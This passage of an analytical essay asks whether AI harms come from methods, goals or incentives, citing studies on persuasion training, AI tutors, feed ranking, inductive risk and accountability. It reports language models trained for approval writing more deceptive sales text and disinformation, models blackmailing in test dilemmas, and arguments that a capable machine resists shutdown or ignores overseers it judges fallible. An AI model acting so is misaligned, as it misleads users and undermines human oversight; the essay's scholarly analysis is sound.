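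A defender can reply that judges and recruiters working without a program also make predictions, often worse ones, as the recruiters in Li and colleagues' hiring study did. The defender can add that some of the seven objections apply to these people too. This reply is strong when someone has to choose among applicants, but weak when the organisation could help people instead of sorting them. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a working paper, takes a middle course. It accepts that isolated prediction tasks are too narrow a basis for such systems, and proposes designing and evaluating the systems as interventions in people's lives.

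### What competition does to goals

Owners sometimes accept a harm because their rivals already accept it. Suppose two shops share their customers equally. One starts using more persuasive but slightly less honest sales pitches and wins 56% of the customers. The other copies it and both return to 50%, but customers now read more misleading pitches. Neither shop wanted this, but a shop that went back to its old pitches alone would lose customers.

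*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated the training that could produce such pitches. (Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, has become a nickname for competitions in which everyone gives up something they value.) Two small language models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the two small models to write more like the winning versions. The table shows the results when training also used the audience's comments. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

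| Task and model | Win rate after training | Share of texts with the harm, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.66% → 4.79% |
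| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.78% → 5.53% |

In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The harms rose even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The simulated audience was also a fair guide to real people in the one case the researchers checked, where human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

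The paper's headline figures need careful reading. The "188.6% more disinformation" is one model's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's disinformation on the same task fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these came from two different ways of training Llama. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

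The table also gives reason to doubt that the models had to lie to win. Only 2.60% of the trained Llama model's pitches misrepresented the product. Even if those pitches won every time, replacing them with honest ones that won half the time would reduce the 5.9-point gain by 1.3 points. A company whose checks caught the false claims could therefore filter them out and keep most of the gain. Qwen's sales results raise the same doubt, because with the simpler kind of training its win rate hardly moved, yet its misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%.

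The experiment also did not vary competition itself. A monopolist that wanted more sales could train its model on customers' choices in the same way. El and Zou showed that an objective that rewards only approval can produce false claims as a by-product, which places the fault in the training objective. It is plausible that rivals would push a company into choosing such an objective, but testing this would require comparing companies, real or simulated, under stronger and weaker competition.

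### Mathematicians against a benchmark

The most prominent complaint about AI in September 2026 concerned systems that worked. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration posted by Tao (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, granted that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields but objected to the goal. They wrote that AI companies were using famous problems as a benchmark, while for mathematicians solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

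The proxy used to work because solving a problem required somebody to develop new ideas, which others then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. A program that delivers a correct proof can skip all this. The medallists feared that a large number of true-or-false answers would leave nobody with a reason to do the slower work, and that students would lose the problems they used to learn from. They also complained of rushed announcements that failed to cite earlier research.

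More than 7,200 people had signed within five days. The replies disagreed with the declaration in quite different ways.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, rejected the letter's premise about the goal of mathematics. He wrote that some mathematicians mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others mainly want to solve problems and need understanding to do so. For the second group, a solution is not a proxy for understanding. Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis, and disclosed that he had early access to OpenAI's models but received no payment. His reply raises the same difficulty as Optum's defence of its hospital program, because anyone who calls a goal misaligned has to say whose purpose it fails to match, and mathematicians don't all have the same purpose.

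Others thought the mathematicians should look at their own incentives. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) pointed out that mathematicians had put million-dollar prizes on seven problems in 2000 and never excluded computers. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that understanding matters most, but noted that universities hire by counting papers. Doğan argued that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Both are right about the history, but a bad incentive in universities doesn't excuse one in companies, and the two could easily make each other worse.

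The economist Tyler Cowen disputed the declaration's claim that the outcome depends largely on who controls the technology. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) suggested that mathematicians could give jobs and status to people who explain results that AI has already proved. This would apply the test of incentives, because it changes the rewards but not the technology or the companies. If understanding then recovered, the profession's own incentives would have been the larger problem. The change would do less to prevent rushed announcements and missing citations, which the companies control.

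In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, one of the companies in question, doubted that any lasting harm would follow. Nguyen wrote that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can absorb. The argument doesn't depend on who employs Nguyen, but it does assume that people will keep studying what the machines produce, which the medallists doubted.

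### Three trials of AI tutors

The same worry, that AI supplies answers without the learning that used to come with them, applies to schools, where researchers can measure how much students learn. In three randomised trials reported in 2026, researchers gave students a tutor based on a language model, and the results differed greatly.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US public university |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
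| Students | 1,763 in junior secondary school | Pupils in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Tool | Google's Gemini in its Guided Learning mode | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | A tutor built into the course |
| How students used it | In lessons, with a teacher leading | Seldom | Took less part in the course's other online activities |
| Result | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations | Small gains | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

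Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that teachers in Sierra Leone agreed to use the tool in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and that 69% of students engaged with it. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports that gains in their Tennessee trial were much like those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports that participation in the university's online course system fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The loss in grades was probably larger for students whose parents hadn't been to university. When the analysis covered all courses instead of only sections of the same course, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support.

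The results fit the view that AI tutors help when a teacher directs their use and do harm when students replace other work with them, but the trials also differed in the students' age, country and subject, in the tutor itself, and in what counted as success. The university trial used course grades, while Google used an outside assessment. According to Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*, the other classes in Sierra Leone carried on with regular classwork, so part of the gain might have come from working on computers or from the attention that a trial brings. Google was also testing its own product.

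To isolate the effect of how a tutor is used, researchers would have to give the same tutor to similar classes and randomly choose which teachers lead the sessions. The tutor's design needs a separate test. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found more promise in tutors that take students through the steps than in general chatbots that give the answer, though they had only 20 studies with strong causal evidence. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), an update from November, counted 52 such studies and still warned against generalising from them to American schools.

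The three trials count against simple claims about AI itself, such as that language-model tutors always damage learning or always help it. The pupils in Sierra Leone did no worse than their neighbours, and the undergraduates did not do better.

### When an incentive explains too much

A weakness of blaming incentives is that the explanation can fit any outcome. If a company's product harms people, a critic can say the company did it for money. If the company repairs the product, the critic can say it did so to protect its reputation, which is also worth money. The critic can likewise blame a government's wish to save money or a charity's wish for donations.

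To be useful, a claim of this kind has to name a particular incentive and predict something that might turn out false. Several kinds of evidence would count against it:

- The harm is just as common among organisations that don't have the incentive.
- The harm stays the same after a law or a new contract removes the incentive.
- Organisations with the same incentive differ widely in how much harm they do.
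- The harm costs the organisation more than it earns, and the people in charge knew that.

Twitter may not need to promote hostility to earn advertising revenue, though critics usually say it does. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down the feed didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Some companies have also found that using surveys of what people want to see keeps users coming back. If both results hold over longer periods, an advertising business can do without much of the hostility, and revenue alone doesn't explain why a company keeps it.

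In a later study of the same site, now called X, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). Posts from accounts people chose to follow tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, while posts the ranking promoted tended to go against them, at −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). The company can earn advertising money from both groups, so the wish for revenue doesn't by itself predict that difference.

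Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and people often reply to posts in order to argue with them. Democrats liked posts that matched their values, but their replies leaned slightly toward posts that didn't. The ranking may therefore show people more of the kinds of posts they argue with. This explanation is uncertain, because the researchers had only 961 reactions from 149 people and didn't test cause and effect.

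To test whether the training objective or the incentive is at fault, X could lower the weight on replies for a random group of users. If the mismatch shrank and revenue did not fall, the fault would lie in the training objective, and X could correct it without giving up its purpose. If revenue fell and X restored the old weight for that reason, the critics would have good evidence that the incentive was to blame.

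## Whether methods and goals can be separated at all

The weight that X's ranking gives to replies is part of both the method and the goal. An engineer who adjusts it would say she is tuning a setting, but the weight also reflects which behaviour the company prefers. If every AI system contains numbers like this one, it may sometimes be impossible to say whether the method or the goal is at fault.

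### The case for neutral tools

Philosophers have long argued about whether a tool can have values of its own. The fullest defence of the view that it can't comes from Joseph Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. Pitt doesn't deny that people design tools for reasons or that tools have effects. He defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that moves them to act, and a piece of metal endorses nothing. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument:

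- If artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts.
- Nobody can do this.
- So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt's main example is the low bridges that the planner Robert Moses built over Long Island's parkways, supposedly to keep out buses and the Black New Yorkers who relied on them to reach the beach. Pitt asks where the racism is on the blueprint, which gives measurements such as the bridge's clearance and the depth of the roadbed. People also see different things in the same object. A university's president may see its football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a route to a professional career.

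Pitt uses the words "trivial sense" to anticipate the easiest objection. Engineers who choose how to cast a concrete ceiling have to weigh cost against safety, so the finished ceiling reflects that weighing. Pitt accepts this but points out that all human decisions involve weighing one thing against another, so the example illustrates a feature of decisions in general rather than anything special about technology.

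### Bridges, benches and cameras

Langdon Winner made Moses's bridges famous in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). He argued that people can settle a political question by building something, and that it stays settled after they have gone. Historians have since disputed whether Moses meant the bridges to exclude anyone. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) points out that this dispute matters less than it seems to, because Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and even a possible example would refute that claim.

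Winner also argued that some technologies require, or strongly favour, a certain kind of social organisation. Nuclear power, for example, seems to need a strict chain of command whatever its owners think of hierarchy. In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) apply this argument to AI in government, arguing that AI's need for data, expertise and infrastructure draws governments into partnerships with private companies and can increase those companies' power. This is convincing for large language models, which few governments could train by themselves. It is much less convincing for AI in general, because the dependence comes from the particular method used. A town council, for example, can fit a regression to its own records on one laptop.

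Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. Against the first, he argues that values in technology often work best when nobody notices them, as with bars that divide a city bench into seats and so stop homeless people from lying down. Heyndels replies, more convincingly, that the premise requires only that a qualified person could identify the value. A programmer could tell from Twitter's code whether it promotes its owner's posts, even though most people couldn't.

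Miller proposes a test to counter the second premise. An artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. The last condition is hard to apply, since a manufacturer could say that the bars on the bench help elderly people stand up. Heyndels argues more directly that we can't tell whether a hammer is broken from its mass and shape alone, because we also have to know what hammers are for. Historians and sociologists find out what things are for by ordinary research, and once we know a function we can judge it as good or bad. Heyndels includes harmful functions that nobody intended. One of Miller's examples is an HP camera that in 2009 followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

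This is enough to refute Pitt's claim that artefacts cannot embody values. It doesn't show that every technology embodies values, and it doesn't move responsibility from people to machines. Heyndels holds that the values come from human intentions or blameworthy ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* reports that most philosophers of technology reject neutrality, and it separates that position from the much more contested claim that machines are moral agents. A critic can therefore say that the hypothetical bank's program is biased against carers without supposing that a program can be guilty. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) similarly says that calling AI good or bad is a category error, but adds that the ways people develop and use it are "emphatically not neutral".

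Miller answers Pitt's charge of triviality by arguing that values built into objects outlast the people who put them there. The bridges stayed up after attitudes to race changed. This answer works well for bridges but less well for much of today's AI. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) observe in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that companies constantly recalibrate the algorithms behind social media, so the politics of these algorithms are less settled than a bridge's. X could change its weight on replies at any time, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. A harmful setting in such a system survives because the owner keeps it. Miller's answer applies better to an old program that a court or ministry still runs after everyone who understood it has left.

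### Choosing which errors to risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that doing science requires value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the *argument from inductive risk*. It can be stated exactly for a program that sorts cases into two classes.

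*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) considers programs that decide whether to keep a donated kidney in the usual sequence of offers or route it outside that sequence. Let p be the probability that the kidney belongs in the sequence. Keeping one that should have left costs 1 unit, and removing one that should have stayed costs β units. On average, then, keeping a kidney costs 1 − p and removing it costs βp. The two are equal when

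p = 1/(1 + β)

and the program should keep any kidney whose probability is at or above that threshold.

| Cost of wrongly removing a kidney (β) | Threshold | Decision when p is 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91% | Remove |
| 0.5 | 67% | Remove |
| 1 | 50% | Keep |
| 9 | 10% | Keep |

The kidney and the prediction are the same in every row. More data would improve the estimate of p but could not determine β, which measures how much one mistake matters compared with the other. To test language models on this point, *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes scenarios that leave out how bad one kind of error would be. The correct response is to give a probability, say what information is missing and make no decision.

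That response is close to Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply to Rudner. Jeffrey thought scientists should supply probabilities and leave decisions to the people who use them. A doctor giving polio vaccine to a child and a vet giving the same vaccine to a monkey may need different degrees of certainty that it contains no active virus, so a scientist who declares it safe once and for all can't serve them both. If Jeffrey is right, the method and the goal can be cleanly separated, because the model only makes the prediction and the hospital chooses β.

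Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, objects that builders take the consequences of errors into account earlier, while training the model. The Prindle Institute (2021), summarising Karaca's argument, explains that builders can weight all errors equally or differently. Equal weighting is also a value judgement, since in a cancer test it means considering a missed tumour just as bad as a false alarm.

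Jeffrey's defenders can reply that builders could train a model to give accurate probabilities and let the hospital decide how much each kind of error matters. Builders can often do this, and it makes it much easier to see who chose what. But the model still reflects some of the builders' judgements. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that researchers already run risks of this kind when they choose methods and decide which data to accept. A builder who accepts records with few women in them has accepted a greater risk of errors about women, whatever threshold the hospital later picks.

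How far methods can be separated from goals is still in dispute. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that because many rules always fit the same data, a learning algorithm can't choose among them without relying on values, and that nobody can cleanly separate scientific values such as simplicity from social ones. In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), Sterkenburg finds parts of this argument hasty, because machine learning theory offers reasons to prefer some algorithms for getting the answer right. Sterkenburg still concludes that anyone who builds a working system will also make other kinds of value judgements.

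Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, defend value-free science by arguing that social values can't set a non-arbitrary threshold either. They may be right that any particular β is hard to justify, but a program that must either keep the kidney or remove it will still behave as though it had a β.

### How a method changes what people want

Supervised learning needs a recorded outcome for every past case, so developers must drop an aim that nobody recorded or replace it with the closest measure in the database. The car-loan company in Passi and Barocas's study, for example, replaced "quality" with credit scores above 500. Managers pursued numerical targets long before computers, but unlike a regression, a clerk told to find good customers can also keep an unrecorded aim in mind.

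Philip Agre, who trained as an AI researcher at MIT and became a critic of the field, observed in "Surveillance and Capture" (1994) that organisations rarely computerise work as people already do it. They first describe the work as a set of standard actions, then get people to work in those units so that the software can keep track. If the hypothetical bank began grading its phone calls, it would need a list of what makes a good call, and its staff would soon learn to make calls that fit the list. The scores might then look more accurate each year, partly because the job had changed to fit the scoring.

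Agre's "Toward a Critical Technical Practice" (1997) is about the assumptions of AI researchers. The field had given everyday words such as "planning" a mathematical meaning while also keeping the everyday one, so almost anything a person does could pass for carrying out a plan. When a planning program failed, researchers tried to build a better planner, and few asked whether people plan most of what they do. Agre and David Chapman, then both graduate students, wrote a program called Pengi that played a video game by responding to what was in front of it, without planning ahead. Other researchers came to classify such programs as "reactive planning". The assumption that action follows a plan had narrowed what the field was trying to build, and it persisted even in the name given to programs that didn't plan ahead. But it was an assumption of one method, since Agre and Chapman built Pengi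 without it.

The price of a method can also change people's behaviour. The philosopher David Morrow has argued that technologies aren't neutral, because they change what each option costs, so people will act differently even if their values stay the same. IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, has published John Danaher's discussion of this view. Suppose one benefit claim in 500 contains an overpayment of $5,000, so checking a claim recovers $10 on average. If a check takes $50 of a clerk's time, a careful official won't check everybody. If a program does it for $1, the same official will check everybody, and 499 people who owe nothing will come under suspicion for each person who owes money. Automation similarly increased the number of reviews in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

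As Pitt would say, the officials still chose to run the checks. But they wanted to save money before the program existed, so that wish can't by itself explain the change. The cheaper method doesn't explain it alone either, because an agency that didn't want the money would have had no use for the method.

### When nobody can divide the blame

Suppose a social network can pick posts with a hand-written rule or a learned model, and can aim to show users the posts they asked for or to maximize engagement. The invented numbers below are abusive replies per thousand users.

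| | Aim: posts users asked for | Aim: engagement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rule | 10 | 15 |
| Learned model | 12 | 60 |

The network uses the learned model to increase engagement, and its harm of 60 is 50 more than the lowest figure in the table. The learned model alone adds 2 and the engagement goal alone adds 5. The other 43 appear only when the network combines the two, perhaps because a hand-written rule is too crude to find the posts that make each user angriest.

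An investigator who wants to divide the 50 has to change one thing at a time, and the result depends on which comes first.

| Order of the changes | Added by the method | Added by the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method first, then goal | 2 | 48 |
| Goal first, then method | 45 | 5 |

The engineers' lawyer would use the top row and the managers' lawyer the bottom one, and neither would be making a mistake. The investigator could average the two rows and blame the method for 23.5 and the goal for 26.5, but that splits the 43 equally, and nothing about the network makes an equal split more accurate than any other.

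The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in 1974, against attempts to say how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from environment. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution to the wall by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure their shares, because neither man has a separate share of the wall.

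Lewontin also warned that statistical shares describe only the population in which they were measured. If every network in an industry pursued engagement, harm would vary only between 15 and 60, and the method would account for all of the variation. If every network used learned models, harm would vary between 12 and 60, and the goal would account for all of it. When nearly every company uses the same technique, as the makers of language models now do, comparisons between them will tend to make goals and incentives look decisive and hide any harm the shared technique causes. Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism and proposes a better measure of causal strength. Any such measure still has to compare what happened with some alternative, and for this network the answer depends on which alternative is chosen.

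Whether two causes interact can depend on whether their effects are added or multiplied. If the four cells held 10, 20, 30 and 60, adding the effects would leave 20 units of harm beyond their sum. Multiplying them would leave none, because one change doubles the harm, the other triples it, and together they make it six times as large. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes how epidemiologists learned to distinguish this kind of statistical interaction from causal interaction. It quotes a definition of "synergism" as the existence of cases in which "both risk factors are needed for the effect", which fits invented citations in court.

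The effect of each repair is still well defined. Starting from 60, returning to the hand-written rule removes 45 and changing the goal removes 48. These effects add up to 93, far more than the 50 to be explained, which is another sign that they aren't shares. The result of a controlled comparison also depends on where it starts. Changing only the method or only the goal adds little harm when starting from the harmless corner of the table, but prevents most of the harm when starting from the system in use. A vendor who tests a new technique only under a benign goal can therefore miss nearly all of the danger.

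### The argument that almost any goal is dangerous

Two views blame something that critics could call AI itself. One of them comes from Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) and Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), and it runs roughly like this:

- A machine could be extremely capable while having almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*.
- Whatever the final goal is, some intermediate steps usually help, such as staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more capable and gaining resources. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*.
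- A capable enough machine will find these steps and take them unless its goal gives it a strong reason not to.
- People need the same resources and may want to switch the machine off, so it will come into conflict with them even if its goal has nothing to do with people.

If shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on leaves nine others within reach, and each of the ten is given a random value, shutdown will be the best outcome only one time in ten. Staying on is therefore better for about 90% of such goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), for machines that choose perfectly in environments with certain symmetries.

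Critics reply that nobody assigns goals at random. Developers train systems towards particular behaviour and can train them not to resist shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their extra training nearly eliminated misconduct such as blackmail when they tested a Claude model on fictional dilemmas. Defenders of the argument can answer that the game-playing agent that ran past the coin had also been trained towards the right goal. Training narrows the range of possible goals, but developers can't yet confirm which one they have produced, and a success rate measured on weaker models may not hold for much stronger ones.

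The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object, in a paper on existential risk and orthogonality, that the first two steps of the argument use "intelligence" in different senses. A machine that could outwit humanity would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis holds only for a narrower skill at finding means to a fixed end. This is a gap in the argument as people often state it, but it offers limited comfort. A machine able to reconsider its goals might keep them, or replace them with others that suit people no better. A machine with only the narrower skill could also do great damage if that skill covered enough subjects, including computer security and persuasion.

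The most constructive objection is that the argument assumes a machine with a fixed goal and no uncertainty about it. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a machine that is uncertain about what people want. Suppose it assigns a plan an 80% chance of benefiting them by 10 and a 20% chance of harming them by 20. The average benefit of going ahead is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the machine lets a well-informed person decide, the person blocks the plan in the bad cases and the average rises to 8, so the machine has a reason not to disable its off switch.

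That reason weakens if the machine estimates that people are poor judges. If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, letting them decide is worth 8 − 12e. This is less than 4 when e is more than a third, so the machine then does better, by its own estimate, if it ignores them. A machine that has far more information than its overseers might well reach that conclusion, or it might become certain about what they want and gain nothing more from asking.

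The danger reduces to a fault of method or goal only if a machine could do the same work without it. If developers could reliably build systems that stay uncertain, accept correction or stop at a limited task, the fault would lie in the objectives they now use and in training that can't guarantee the intended result. Making the machine weaker would also remove the danger, but that change fails the test set for the thesis at the start because the machine would then do less. Nobody has yet demonstrated a method that removes the danger and keeps the capability at every level of strength, or proved that no such method exists. The danger Omohundro and Bostrom describe therefore remains the best candidate for a fault in AI itself. Even so, it requires both strong optimisation and a goal that omits something people need, much as the network's 60 required both a capable model and the wrong aim.

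### The argument that the aim is the mistake

"How AI Fails Us" (2021), by Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, faults AI for its leading vision, of large autonomous systems that outperform people at more and more tasks, rather than for a risk that machines will escape control. The paper argues that this vision is based on a mistaken idea of intelligence, which in people is largely social. Builders who hold the vision measure progress by how well a machine imitates or beats a person, so they learn how to replace people and neglect how to help them work together. The vision also concentrates money and decisions in a small group of engineers. The paper argues for supporting projects in the tradition of the personal computer, Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with online public consultation instead.

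Later work supports part of this. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that attempts to define artificial general intelligence in purely technical terms hide judgements about which abilities are desirable. The term usually means a machine that matches people across most kinds of work. A definition that counts passing a law exam but not calming a frightened client treats the first skill as more important.

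The criticism that the vision is unproductive has held up less well, because general-purpose models produced some of the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. The criticism that it concentrates power is stronger, since only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. But a few companies could also control helpful systems, so changing the aim wouldn't be enough to spread power.

Siddarth and colleagues' argument can be restated as a criticism of people's goals more easily than Omohundro and Bostrom's can, because it names alternatives that people have already built. The word "AI" may obscure this. If it means the project of building autonomous machines to outperform people, a mistake in that aim is a mistake in AI itself. If it also includes hiring programs and hospital scores, that project is only one of the things people could do with AI. The dispute is then about what researchers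 and investors should fund. A fair test would give both kinds of project similar funding and compare what people gained, but nobody has run one. The trials of AI tutors at least suggest that the same kind of system can serve either aim.

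## Who answers for the harm and which remedy fits

For the hypothetical social network, nobody could say how much of the harm came from the learned model and how much from the goal of engagement. The abused users don't need to know this to hold someone responsible, because one company chose both. The split matters more when one company built the model and another set its goal. Even then, if the harm can't be divided, many courts can order any one of the wrongdoers to pay for all of it and let that one recover part of the money from the others.

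People are also responsible when the fault lies in the method, because they chose to rely on it. A state agency in Arkansas used a program to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Hoffmann reports that the program mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people who depended on it. Despite continuing complaints, neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

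Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for an outcome only if that person contributed to it, could have foreseen it and was free to act differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains how computers complicate all three conditions, for example by hiding the link between a person's actions and their much later effects. The entry also distinguishes responsibility from *liability*, the legal duty to compensate. An insurer may have to pay for a crash without having done anything wrong, and an engineer may be to blame for a flaw that never led to a claim.

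### Four barriers to accountability

Helen Nissenbaum's "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996) describes four reasons why people so often escape answering for harm done with computers:

- *Many hands.* So many people work on a system that no single contribution looks like the cause.
- *Bugs.* People treat software errors as a fact of nature, like bad weather, so nobody has to explain a particular one.
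- *The computer as scapegoat.* Staff say that the computer made the mistake, and the questions stop there.
- *Ownership without liability.* Companies claim full property rights in their software, while their licences disclaim responsibility for what it does.

Nissenbaum's main example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Earlier models had hardware that cut off the beam when the settings were dangerous, but the Therac-25 relied on software for this. One of the software errors also existed in an earlier model, where the hardware had kept it from hurting anyone.

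Saying that a bug caused the accidents is accurate, but it draws attention to the programmer's mistake and away from the decision to remove the hardware protection. The word "hallucination" can have the same effect today, because it describes what a language model did but leaves out who decided to sell the model for legal research or not to check the citations.

*The many-hands and many-causes problems* (Reinhart, 2022) distinguishes the problem of many hands, which involves many people, from the problem of many causes, where harm comes from a combination of factors that nobody anticipated. A company can address many hands by naming one person who must approve each release. This helps less with many causes, because that person may not foresee the combination either.

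Nissenbaum recommended a clear standard of care for software makers, and strict liability for consumer software and other programs with a large effect on people. Under strict liability, a maker pays for the harm a defective product causes even if the maker was careful. Victims are compensated without a long search for who was at fault, but this can also mean that nobody finds out. Nissenbaum therefore wanted to keep accountability, which includes explaining what happened, separate from liability.

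### Machines that learn, and the responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that some harms done by learning machines have nobody to answer for them. The argument runs:

- People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
- A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on after it has left the factory.
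- Its maker and its operator therefore can't predict, even in principle, everything it will do.
- So for some of its actions, it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines, and would have to face the gap.

People can often predict how frequently a machine will fail without being able to predict when. If a scanner misreads 3% of 10,000 X-rays, the hospital should expect about 300 errors, though it can't tell which patients they will affect. Whoever accepts that rate has chosen to accept those errors. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which general-purpose language models made things up in 58% to 88% of their answers to checkable questions about American federal court cases. A lawyer who knows this can't claim that an invented case was unforeseeable.

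In another reply, Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini pointed out in 2006 that the law has long made people pay for harms they couldn't predict in detail, such as those done by their animals. This closes the gap in compensation but not in blame, since the owner of a dog that bites for the first time may have done nothing wrong.

Others doubt that the gap exists or that it matters. Daniel Tigard's "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) argues that holding someone responsible includes practices such as demanding reasons and improvement, which remain possible when nobody deserves punishment. Peter Königs (2022) asks what would be so bad about a gap if victims receive compensation and companies still have reasons to take care. John Danaher (2022) even welcomes some gaps, because they could spare people the guilt of tragic choices, such as which of two patients gets the last bed. Companies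 could use Danaher's argument to avoid blame, so it is safest to apply it only to choices that are tragic whoever makes them.

These replies leave a smaller gap, for kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected or found by testing. It shrinks as researchers publish their findings. Before 2025, a developer might not have expected that rewarding a model for cheating on coding tasks would lead to wider misbehaviour, but developers have now had fair warning. Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning in use, whereas companies do most of a language model's training before release and decide when to release each new version.

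### Operators who take the blame

People are sometimes too quick to find someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

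One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but an indicator on the control panel suggested it had closed. The indicator showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Critics blamed the operators, who had acted on misleading information.

Cars that partly drive themselves raise the same problem. According to Hoffmann, the US road-safety regulator found that in many crashes the car handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. Doctors can have time to act but little freedom. NarxCare, a program used in many American states, scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform doctors' decisions. But doctors fear losing their licences if they seem to prescribe too much, and in some states the police can search the records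 without a warrant. Many doctors therefore follow the score, and some patients in severe pain go without medicine.

Before blaming an operator, an assessor should ask whether the person had the necessary information, enough time, the authority to overrule the system, and no reason to fear punishment for doing so. Roberto Mata's lawyers easily met these conditions and so deserve blame. They filed excerpts from the cases nearly six weeks after Avianca warned that the cases couldn't be found. A driver who has less than a second to react doesn't meet the condition of having enough time.

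Adding a human reviewer is a poor remedy if the reviewer lacks what the test requires, because the main result is another person to blame.

### Matching the remedy to the source

Each diagnosis implies a remedy, and what happens afterwards can reveal that the diagnosis was wrong.

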